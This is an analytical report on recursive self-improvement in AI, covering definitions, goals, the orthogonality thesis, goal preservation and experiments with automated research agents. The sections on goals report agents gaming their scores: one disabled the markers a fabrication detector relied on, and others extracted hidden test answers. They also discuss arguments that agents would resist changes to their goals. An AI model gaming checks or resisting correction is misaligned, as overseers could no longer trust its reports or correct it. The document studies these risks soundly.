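# Recursive self-improvement: which capabilities could accelerate and what limits them

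## What recursive self-improvement is and the four things it could improve

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, and the improved systems become better at improving the next ones. In 1965, before the phrase was in use, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could also design better machines. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) think that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its dangers, popularised the phrase and may have coined it, in texts of 2001 and 2008.

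Recursive self-improvement was a thought experiment for decades, but it now at least partly describes how AI companies work. When AI works on AI, several things could improve, and one can improve without the others. A system can become a better programmer without learning other things any faster, and it can learn faster while still pursuing the wrong aim. Greater intelligence also doesn't, by itself, provide a measurement that nobody has taken. How far the process can go depends on which of these things is improving, whether its gains lead to further gains, and whether the others have to improve too.

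### Making a current model

Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on large language models. A large language model is a neural network that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, a company runs a vast body of text and code through the network. A training program compares each prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The average error is called the loss. After trillions of words, the network has learned grammar, facts and much of the skill that went into the texts, but it only uses them to continue documents.

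In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, an evaluator scores the attempts, and the training program makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. The scores can come from people, from a second model that imitates people's ratings, or from a verifier, an automatic check such as a test suite or proof checker that separates right answers from wrong ones. A verifier can score millions of attempts for little money, which is one reason this kind of training has gone furthest in programming and mathematics.

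Engineers put ordinary software, called the harness or scaffolding, around the finished weights. It includes standing instructions, tools, a memory, and a loop that returns the result of each action to the model. The harness turns a model that answers once into an agent that works through a task over many steps, running code and responding to the results.

All of this uses computing power, or compute, in three ways. Training compute is used to train the final model. Experimental compute is used to test research ideas, usually on smaller models. Inference compute is used to run finished models, including the agents that now do research work inside the companies. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. By one simple measure from Cunningham and colleagues, the training compute needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, an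 OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

AI now contributes to nearly every stage. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) already listed programs that searched for good network designs, training settings and better rules for adjusting weights, although people had to define the space each program searched. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that went into the company's codebase as of May 2026. Models also generate training data, grade other models' answers, edit harnesses and run experiments.

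Anthropic divides the work of building a leading model into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results, picking the next idea). The company reports that in both, people still set the goal but increasingly leave the method to Claude. The work left to people is mostly research judgement, the skill of choosing problems, deciding what evidence would settle them, and knowing when to give up an approach.

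### Four claims under one name

Whether recursive self-improvement has already begun depends on the definition. The loosest definition covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes almost every technology in human history. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the phrase aside and define four narrower terms.

| Claim | What it asserts | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
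| Feedback loop | The output of a process becomes an input to its next round | Slow progress, or progress that fades |
| Automatability of AI research | AI can on its own make technical improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at equal cost | Companies that go on employing researchers |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress keeps speeding up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing | People still at work in the loop, and a slowdown later |
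| Intelligence explosion | AI capability reaches infinity in finite time | In looser use, no more than very rapid growth driven by AI itself |

"Recursive Self-Improvement", a 2008 post by Yudkowsky reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), uses a savings bond to show a feedback loop at its simplest. If an investor spends the interest each year, the total received grows linearly. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, the money grows exponentially, because each year's return depends on what has already accumulated. Even this growth is not acceleration in the sense used in the table, because the money grows by the same percentage every year.

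Economists express the difference as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input while the others stay fixed. A bond holding that is one per cent larger pays one per cent more interest, so the elasticity is one. Self-sustaining acceleration needs an elasticity above one, which means that a one per cent increase in the stock of methods must speed up the discovery of further methods by more than one per cent.

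Real loops can be weaker than the bond. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, set out to build computer tools that would help a team build better computer tools. By 1968 his group could demonstrate hypertext and video conferencing, but in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and dispersed. The economist Robin Hanson raised the case in 2008 because conditions had looked ideal for a runaway loop, yet the tools never seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. He thought useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the output of Engelbart's tools fed back too weakly into the people who made them.

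The gap between acceleration and explosion is easiest to see in equations. Let *y* stand for capability, starting above one.

- If dy/dt = y, growth is exponential and its percentage rate is constant.
- If dy/dt = y ln y, the percentage rate itself rises without limit, yet *y* is finite at every date.
- If dy/dt = y², then *y* becomes infinite at a definite moment.

In the middle case, growth speeds up forever but never reaches infinity. Nothing physical can reach infinity, so the last case means in practice that growth will keep speeding up until something outside the equation stops it.

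Automation and acceleration can each happen without the other. Good assumed that machines able to design better machines would bring on an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues object that ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, or that the loop may hit a bottleneck, an essential input that grows so slowly that adding more of the others helps little. A company could then hand all of its research to machines and still see progress slow down. The definition of self-sustaining acceleration holds human labour constant rather than removing it, so progress could in principle speed up every year while the same few hundred people kept choosing the direction.

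Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" more narrowly than most, reserving it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. It says this has not happened. Under the broader definition at the start of this section, the process is under way to some degree, since Claude writes code for training later Claudes, and the later ones write it better. The narrow definition suits questions of control because it marks the point where people no longer need to be involved. It is a poor guide to speed because, in one future Anthropic describes, efficiency gains compound while people still set the research directions and judge the results.

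### Refinement and recursion

A model can draft an answer, criticise the draft and write a better one without itself changing, so its next conversation starts from the same place. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls this local improvement. It calls a change that carries over into later use persistent adaptation, and reserves the term recursive development for changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future updates. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) makes much the same distinctions. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) sets a slightly lower bar, requiring only that a system take part in modifying itself, keep the modifications, and use the revised version in later work and later improvement.

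An older scale classifies self-improving programs by whether their ability to improve also improves. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits its three levels to Yampolskiy (2015), whose *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* surveyed the types of self-improving program then known. At the lowest level, a program changes its own code without getting better at anything, as some computer viruses do to escape detection. Weak recursive self-improvement raises performance within a fixed framework, with diminishing returns, as in an automated search for good network designs. In strong recursive self-improvement, the improving mechanism also improves. As of July 2026, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* found no deployed system that had convincingly reached this level.

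The research literature is lopsided in the same way. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, about three quarters of them from 2026, by what improves and by who validates the improvement. It counts 393 papers on behaviour during use, 340 on training with data or rewards that the system generates, 318 on the evaluator, 139 on automated research, and 60 on theory, limits and safety. Its main distinction is between bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside evaluator, and open-ended recursive self-improvement, which also changes the criteria or the mechanism of improvement. Nearly all the papers study the bounded kind. In most of them, an automatic signal drives the loop and people audit the outcome.

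The corpus is a sample from search queries, one person did the sorting and corrections, and the most advanced practice takes place inside companies that publish only part of what they do, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The near absence of published work in one area is therefore weak evidence about what the laboratories are doing. "Bounded" describes the criterion, and a system can still improve a great deal against a fixed criterion. For example, chess programs have used the game's unchanging rules to become far stronger than any human player, and there will always be more theorems for a proof checker to verify.

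### What the "self" is

In Yudkowsky's 2008 post, the self being improved is a single program. He imagines an AI asked to write a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories. This looks like any other programming problem, except that the AI stores its own memories with X. If it succeeds, it can replace X with the new algorithm, and a slightly different mind then works on the next problem.

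Little of the work in AI companies looks like that. Agents write and test training code rather than redesigning their own weights, and a company runs that code on many thousands of chips to train another model. The new model may have the old one's name, but it has none of its weights. The "self" that improves is therefore a series of models. Yudkowsky's program does have one close equivalent today, an agent that edits its own harness, which is ordinary code that the agent can read. Chen and colleagues call this the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself.

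The engineer Eric Drexler defines recursive improvement more broadly still. He argues that AI research and development consists of loosely connected tasks, such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for architectures, designing chips, and testing products. No task requires a system that can do everything. AI tools can provide each one as a service, and one of those services is developing new services. Recursive improvement is then a property of the whole arrangement, and calling that arrangement an agent would not make it any simpler. In his view, the process might produce a self-transforming agent but does not need one to drive it.

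Later papers use similar definitions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" in a purely structural sense and describes a loop that can run through code and designs, data, or a division of labour among many agents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows the loop to include people, automated evaluators and infrastructure, but requires anyone who claims autonomous improvement to specify how much the people contribute and where.

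Yudkowsky had already objected to widening the term this way. He argued that if farming counts as self-improvement because it fed more inventors, the term no longer identifies what is new about a mind that can change its own thinking algorithms. He wrote that inventing science is not rewriting one's neural circuitry. Hanson replied that one can describe anything new as either unprecedented or another instance of something familiar, and that the question is which description is more useful.

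The wide description is more useful for studying limits, because a company with its machines has visible inputs (staff, chips, electricity, data), and any of them can run short. But Yudkowsky's point still applies, because it matters what the company improves. A better learning algorithm, unlike better payroll software, changes how well all of the company's later models can learn.

### Four things that could improve

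Chen and colleagues sort improvements by the part of a system they change. They state that their scheme takes the objective as given, so it cannot show whether a criterion is still the right one. Sorting by kind of capability is more useful for asking which capabilities can contribute to their own growth. The four kinds below are a working division, not an established taxonomy.

Goals are what a system, or the loop that improves it, is trying to achieve, including which problems it chooses to work on. They may be specified in a scoring rule, written instructions or a company's research plan. The skill of choosing problems well, called research judgement, belongs with task knowledge instead.

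In this report, general intelligence means the ability to learn new tasks and solve unfamiliar problems efficiently, as distinct from skills already held. Drexler illustrates the difference with a child and an expert. People call a child intelligent because of how well it learns, though it can do very little yet. They call an expert intelligent because of what the expert can do, and would still do so if an injury stopped the expert from forming new memories. AI companies routinely separate learning from skill, since they can freeze a trained model and sell it as a fixed product while the learning continues elsewhere.

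Task knowledge is skill at particular kinds of work, such as writing code or playing Go. Scientific knowledge is the set of true general claims about the world or mathematics, including those nobody knows yet. In practice, it grows when someone establishes one of these claims. A cyclist, for example, has task knowledge of balance but may have no scientific knowledge of it.

This division most closely resembles the one in Yudkowsky's 2008 post, which has five levels with boundaries he called semi-arbitrary. The object level holds actual problems, like building a bridge. The knowledge level holds things like how gravity works, and the metaknowledge level holds knowledge of how to discover things, with science as the model case. The cognitive level is the algorithms that do the thinking, which in humans are the brain's circuitry. The metacognitive level above it is whatever built those algorithms.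 Natural selection built them in humans, and programmers build them in an AI, though eventually the AI might do so itself.

General intelligence corresponds roughly to the cognitive level, and scientific knowledge to the knowledge level. Metaknowledge belongs partly to each, since scientific method is partly a body of claims and partly a skill. The metacognitive level is the improvement loop itself rather than a capability. Goals have no level of their own, which is a serious gap for anyone asking whether a loop could change its own goals.

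Yudkowsky kept cognition and knowledge separate because, he argued, projects that entered facts into a database by hand produced almost no intelligence. In his view, however many facts these systems held, they lacked the underlying machinery to use them. The point holds up, but large language models complicate it because pretraining builds the facts and the machinery for using them at the same time and in the same weights. General intelligence and task knowledge therefore differ in function, and we should not expect to find a boundary between them inside the network.

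Some writers on AI risk instead sort self-improvement into layers: hardware, learning, program code, the goal system, the number of copies working together, and the resources a system can acquire. On this account, returns shrink within each layer, while gains in different layers multiply. The scheme does include goals, but it groups playing Go against oneself with running a laboratory experiment, since both are learning, although the first needs only a computer and the second has to wait for physical processes. It also treats chips and money as things that improve. It is more useful to treat them as inputs, which may or may not keep pace with the improvements that need them.

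### Trying the division on cases

A program that starts with only the rules of Go and plays against itself until no human can beat it gains an enormous amount of task knowledge. Its goal is still to win. Its general intelligence is also the same, because its learning algorithm has not changed, and a fresh copy set to learn chess would begin with random moves. Whether it has gained scientific knowledge is less clear. Go has a finite board, so "Black can win from here" is a mathematical statement that is either true or false, and the program in effect makes good guesses about many such statements. But each guess is about a particular position, and winning games with these guesses doesn't establish a general claim. Someone who studied the games, stated a principle of opening play and showed that it held would have added a small piece of scientific knowledge.

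If the programmers then change the reward so that the program earns points for its margin of victory and not just for winning, its skill does not change at first. Further training will produce a different player, one that takes risks for territory it does not need. The rewards cannot be used to decide whether this player is better, because each version scores higher than the other on the reward it was trained with. Changing the reward changes the program's goal, and judging whether that is an improvement requires some other standard.

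The same case shows that a training loop and the system it produces can have different goals. Drexler notes that rewards shape behaviour during training, and that the trained system then works without receiving any. Its aims are whatever its behaviour actually serves, which may not be the objective that people wrote down for the training loop.

A better learning algorithm sometimes raises general intelligence. If it reaches the same strength at Go from a tenth of the games, and needs similarly less data for chess, translation and predicting protein shapes, then the ability to learn has risen. If it needs less data only for Go, somebody has built task knowledge of Go into the algorithm. An algorithm that produces the same model with half the computing power raises algorithmic efficiency, but the model learns no better than before until the company uses the saved computing power to train a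 stronger one.

Most advances fall somewhere between general and specific, but one distinction matters especially for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the wider economy. An AI could become very good at cutting the cost of training AI while improving little at law, nursing or bridge design, so self-improvement could be working well while most people noticed little change.

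Ten years of new satellite measurements of the ocean's surface temperature are data, meaning facts about particular places and dates. On their own, they don't add to any of the four. They may provide the missing evidence for a general claim about how the ocean stores heat, which is scientific knowledge. A forecasting model that trains on them gains task knowledge. The AI that uses the measurements in either way might have been capable of doing so a decade earlier, had they existed.

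A discovery about AI training is awkward to classify because it seems to belong under two headings. Some years ago, researchers found that a language model's loss falls in a regular way as they add computing power, data and weights, so experiments on small models predict the results of large ones. This counts as scientific knowledge because it is a general claim about the world, established by experiment. But a company that uses it to balance the size of its next model against the amount of data also gets more learning from the same computing power. Yudkowsky's memory algorithm is similar, because it solves an outside problem and turns out to improve the solver too.

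It is more informative to count a discovery about machine learning as two events than to call the overlap a fault in the division. The first event is the discovery becoming known. The second is the gain in general intelligence, which comes later, once a company has written the code, found the chips and finished a training run. That gain may never come if the discovery helps only at a scale nobody can afford. Many of the limits on the loop come from the delay and cost between the two events. A discovery about the ocean, however important, has no comparable second event, because a model that trains on it will predict the ocean better but won't learn any faster.

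## Whether a system can improve its own goals

People use the word "goal" for the score a system is measured by, for a model's lasting values and for the choice of problem to work on. Suppose a company puts a team of agents to work on its next coding model. The score is the share of programming problems in a test suite that each version solves. The lasting values are the finished model's tendencies that appear in every task, such as being honest with users or flattering them. The choice of problem is somebody's decision to work on coding rather than translation or chip design.

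Improving a goal means different things for different kinds of goal. A scoring method improves when its scores more closely match what people wanted to measure, whether or not the scores rise. A choice of problem improves when it leads to more useful results for the same effort, though it may take years to find out. People have not agreed on a test for whether values have improved, and much of the philosophical argument is about whether such a test is possible.

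### When the score rises

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that rewrites its own harness while the language model inside it stays fixed. In each round, a search program picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those that score well and have produced few new versions. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a change to its code and makes it. The search program tests the new version and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

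The higher score seems to reflect a real improvement. The same agent solved 28.9 per cent of the tasks on a second benchmark, which the search had not used to select it, compared with 14.2 per cent for the original agent. The gains also tapered off sooner when the original agent made all the changes than when each version changed itself.

In a second run, Zhang and colleagues set the system to fix a fault in the language model, which sometimes wrote out a test run, complete with passing results, without having run anything. Their detector relied on markers that the harness recorded whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own prose, the model had fabricated the tool use. One version of the agent stopped recording the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the detector had nothing to find. That version got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two changes in its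 line of descent, without fixing the fault. The best version that did not game the score reached 1.67.

Without intervention, the loop would have ranked the worse solution first. The agent gamed the check even though the researchers had hidden the checking code from it, and they saw more gaming when they left the code visible.

A score is nearly always a stand-in for something harder to measure, so a change can raise it either by doing the job better or by exploiting the difference between the score and what it stands for. A search that keeps whatever scores highest will keep both kinds of change, and the more versions it tries, the more likely it is to find an exploit. This is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In a self-improving loop the exploit can also spread, because later versions are built from high scorers. Zhang and colleagues warn that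 if benchmarks miss properties such as safety, a loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations. They found no harmful behaviour in their own agents, and a single gamed metric, tested on three tasks, is weak evidence that such faults compound.

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not improve the way it was scored, because people fixed both the benchmarks and the rule for choosing parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search by how productive a whole branch of the family tree is. People chose this measure too, though it may well be a better one.

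Some training methods let a model change its own objective. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) classifies self-improvement methods by which parts of a system each can change. In self-rewarding methods, those parts include the objective, because the model grades its own answers and learns from the grades. The paper lists the reliability of these self-generated judgements as an open problem. The grades will also rise if the model merely becomes more lenient, and to detect this somebody has to compare them with human ratings or another independent check.

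### Whether intelligence brings better values

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that a system clever enough to redesign itself would not necessarily be wise enough to want the right things. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake.

1. Intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends.
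2. Such skill can serve any end, since a search for good plans works the same way whichever goal it starts from.
3. Becoming more intelligent does not force any particular final goal on an agent.
4. So more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

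The dispute is mostly about the third premise. David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, and if he was right, learning could not produce a new final goal by itself. Bostrom does not rely on Hume. He argues that even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become very intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

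The main objection is that better reasoning also corrects values. If there are moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them is moved to act on them, a sufficiently good reasoner should end up with good goals. Bostrom replies with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning. Likewise, an agent might plan very well but lack whatever ability is needed to grasp moral facts.

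The reply works only because it defines intelligence narrowly. The remaining claim is about which minds are possible, not about which minds a given training method will produce. A language model learns to continue moral arguments along with everything else in its training text, so its moral reasoning probably does improve with its other skills, but this doesn't show that the reasoning governs its actions. John Danaher adds in *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, that Bostrom answers his critics by relying on the possibility of final goals that are both overwhelming and stable over time. The thesis therefore depends partly on whether an agent's goals would survive its own improvement.

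### Keeping a goal while changing everything else

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. These include improving themselves and protecting their goals. The argument that they will protect their goals, which Bostrom also makes, has three premises.

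1. The agent chooses actions by how well their expected results serve the final goals it has now.
2. It can foresee that its future self will act on whatever goals that future self has.
3. A future self with different final goals would usually achieve less of what the agent wants now.

A rational agent has a reason to resist changes to its final goals, even while it replaces its memory, skills and code. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), published on Omohundro's site Self-Aware Systems, gives the example of a chess robot that resists having checkers added to its goals because it would then play less chess. The argument does not cover intermediate goals, which any sensible agent changes when it learns something new.

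An agent might sometimes have reason to change its own goals. It might adopt keeping promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, because otherwise nobody would trade with it. It might drop part of a goal that is unlikely ever to matter enough to justify the resources needed to store it. Omohundro mentions a defeated military system that would accept partial changes to its goals rather than be destroyed.

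Omohundro's critics question whether AI systems seek goals in the sense his argument requires. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on the blog of Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, makes this objection. It has some force against current language models, which have many learned tendencies but no final goal stored separately in their weights. Omohundro expects self-improvement to change that. In his *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he considers a machine that wants to play both chess and checkers. It has to decide how to weigh them before it can act, so it will want to state its preferences exactly, as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. But many different utility functions could fit the same unclear preferences, and choosing one already changes the system's goals, so the preservation argument applies properly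 only once the goals are definite.

A system that wants to keep its goal may still be unable to. Omohundro's agent changes itself and can leave its goal alone. A language model that helps make its successor is helping to train new weights, and it would face the same problem people face now, of getting a training process to produce the values they intended. Anthropic considers it possible that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood. It also considers it possible that models will be aligned enough to find new solutions, or wise enough to halt development if they can't. Neither goal independence nor goal preservation implies that one outcome is more likely than the other.

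### Better by whose standard

An agent that compares a new final goal with its present one is in the same position as the Go programmers who changed the reward, because each goal tends to rate highest by its own standard. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* is a theoretical program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite helps. According to *Goedel Machines*, it may change even its utility function, but only if the new values are provably better according to the old ones.

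A system could still revise its goals in a worthwhile way. It could remove contradictions among them, or it might have a final goal about its own goals. Bostrom gives the example of wanting to become an agent motivated by compassion. But many terrible goals are consistent with one another, and a system must already want to become compassionate before it can revise its goals for that reason. Calling the new goals better, rather than just different or more consistent, requires a standard that the self-improvement loop cannot change. That standard might be the considered judgement of the people affected, or moral facts if there are any.

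AI systems can already help improve the values of AI systems, as long as somebody has first defined what counts as an improvement and found a way to measure it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports on agents running Claude Opus 4.8 that retrain models to reduce one fault at a time, such as deception or sycophancy. Benchmarks fixed in advance measure whether each fix works, and under those conditions guidance from experienced human researchers did not improve the agents' results.

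### Choosing what to work on

Of the different senses of "goal", the choice of which problem to work on has the most evidence. Companies have not given AI systems this choice so far. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed agents inside four leading AI companies and saw no sign that the companies let the agents steer research or control spending.

Anthropic has tested a smaller kind of choice, the next step in an investigation. It collected 129 moments when its researchers, working with Claude on open-ended problems in early 2026, had gone off on a detour. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's idea or the researcher's was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and the best model of April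 2026 did so 64 per cent.

The 64 per cent figure does not mean the model is the better researcher, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the human's choice had room for improvement. On 127 other moments, when the human's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The rise between models is more informative because they faced the same moments, but it amounts to about 17 moments, and the judge was a Claude model. In every case, a person had already chosen the problem.

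Agents had more freedom in a project on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This is a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than they are. A method's score is the share it closes of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days tuning four known methods and closed 23 per cent of the gap. Nine Claude agents then worked in parallel for five days, 800 hours of agent time in all, and closed 97 per cent at a cost of about $18,000.

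The comparison was unequal because the agents had far more working hours and the researchers were only tuning existing methods. The result is still striking because the agents devised their own ideas and experiments. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also worked on new data, recovering 94 per cent of the gap in mathematics and 47 per cent in coding. A trial in the company's production training system gave no significant gain.

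People chose the problem, designed the scoring, and gave each agent a different, vague direction to start from. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and made less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the researchers had. The scoring also needed people because the agents found ways to cheat. One agent worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching how the score changed. Others ran the code they were supposed to be judging to see whether it worked. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and each time they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

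*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent without a fixed score. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. It had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model use and separate credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers. On a scale of one to six, one of the agent's papers got a two and the other a one, both clear rejections.

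The agents did all the engineering, and the original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents then tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and never started again from scratch. One had planned to spend at least 36 hours comparing three methods but settled on the first method after five hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw much the same failures, except that this agent spent its whole budget in about two days.

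Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the core team are also known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely, which they disclose. None of this makes the papers look better than they were, but stronger models have since come out. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argues more broadly that agents left alone repeat themselves when they need new ideas, like a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. The undirected agents in the weak-to-strong project did converge in this way, but they also beat the human result, so convergence does not always prevent success when there is a clear score to improve.

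Even in the NeurIPS study, people supplied the research question. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, left more of that choice to six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model worked on seven recent papers on language technology twice, once as a single researcher and once as a team of copies of itself. In each run it proposed five cheap experiments and ranked them before any had been run. One of the 84 runs produced nothing because the model's provider refused the requests. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments from the remaining runs, and AI auditors judged 194 of them, nearly half, to be sound, valuable and new. But Kanke could not show that an agent's top choice was any better than the experiment it had written down first, and only about 5 per cent of the experiments opened a new direction. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reported a similar result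 with an agent that chose its own questions and carried them through to finished papers. AI reviewers thought the papers might suit a workshop, but rated their novelty and generality low.

An agent comes closest to setting the goal of a loop when it writes a benchmark, because the benchmark becomes the score for the next round. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent design benchmarks for other research agents. Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 out of 100 on the benchmark the agent made unaided, which left later models little room to improve. Opus 5 scored 65.9 and 84.4 on two benchmarks the agent made with detailed human direction. A single sentence of direction helped less. The unaided result comes from one run, and the detailed direction included hand-picked source material, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the advice from that of the sources.

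### Whether research judgement is one more skill

Anthropic suggests that "research taste" might be a capability that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. It also argues that taste may matter less than researchers think, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The weak-to-strong project offers some support for this. If experiments need few enough resources, trying many ideas can partly replace knowing which to try. The hard part is then designing an evaluation that shows which ideas worked.

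Training a skill requires some signal of success, and for research judgement that signal is slow and noisy. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the AI reviewers that kept rejecting their agents' papers could provide one. A reviewer that could reliably tell good research from bad could serve as a verifier in reinforcement learning. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether these reviewers can recognise a good one. Another possible signal comes from running every proposed experiment, as Kanke's design does. Researchers normally see results only from the experiments they chose to run, but this design also shows what the rejected ones would have found. A company with enough computing power could collect many such records and train on them.

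Training on a record of past experiments would probably teach a model to predict which experiments will work and which will be informative. This is a large part of research judgement, and there is no obvious reason why models could not learn it. But this training would not by itself settle which results are worth having. For example, whether to spend a year making models cheaper or making them more honest depends on what one values, and cannot be settled by looking at past experiments.

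### Improving together

Weston and Foerster, of Meta, conclude that the field should stop trying to remove people from the process of improving AI. They propose co-improvement, in which companies train AI specifically to do research with people, from choosing problems to analysing errors, so that both get better at it. They expect this to be faster than autonomous self-improvement because people and AI are currently good at different things, and because skills improve most when developers target them, as happened with coding. They also expect it to be safer, because an autonomous system told to "solve AI" may pursue an objective that leaves out human needs, and people who take part at every step have more chances to notice.

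Their paper is a position paper and reports no measurements. Later experiments support its claim about speed only in some conditions. Human direction helped when agents had to decide what a benchmark should test, and even vague starting points helped in the weak-to-strong project. It did not help when agents were fixing known faults against fixed benchmarks, and prescribing a detailed workflow made the weak-to-strong agents worse. People seem to help most when the goal is not yet settled. Li and colleagues, who include Weston, expect even that advantage to change as models get stronger.

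The argument about safety does not depend on people being faster or cleverer than the system. If "better goals" needs a standard from outside the loop, people can keep supplying one after their research advice has stopped being useful. To do this, they must still be able to understand what the agents have done, but Wen and colleagues expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard for people to check.

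## Whether general intelligence can raise itself

Someone who learns quickly may also be good at working out how to learn faster. If the same holds for AI systems, general intelligence could contribute directly to its own growth. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. In two sentences, he concluded that it could design still better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Most of the paper presents a theory of how the brain stores meaning and memories.

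Good's argument has three premises, although his wording passes over the last of them.

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity can therefore design better machines than people can.
3. The gains do not shrink from one round of design to the next.
4. So machine intelligence will go on growing until it is far beyond human intelligence.

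### One round of improvement

Designing an AI is mostly intellectual work, such as choosing an architecture, writing training code and interpreting results. But developing one also requires running experiments and making chips, so a machine that surpassed everyone at the intellectual work could still have to wait for these. Good also compared his machine with one person at a time, but thousands of people contribute to a current model. A machine slightly cleverer than the best researcher might not out-design a whole company, though ten thousand copies of it might.

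In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) explains why a machine that is better than people at designing machines could improve on itself. If people designed the machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. Since it is a better designer than they are, it can design something better than their best, and therefore better than itself. This assumes that a better designer can produce a more intelligent machine, not just the same machine sooner or for less money.

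Some people doubt that anything can deliberately make something more intelligent than itself. Yampolskiy sketches a proof that this is impossible, but it depends on counting any ability a program could acquire as one it already has, which would also mean that no student could learn algebra. In the proof, a program that cannot solve a certain problem rewrites itself into one that can. The rewriting is then part of solving the problem, so the original program could solve it all along, which is a contradiction.

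### Why the gains must not shrink

Chalmers's reasoning guarantees only one round of improvement. The next machine will be better than people at design, but people did not design it, so that doesn't mean it can improve on itself. A long series of improvements requires each machine to be a sufficiently better designer than the one before. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis: whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion.

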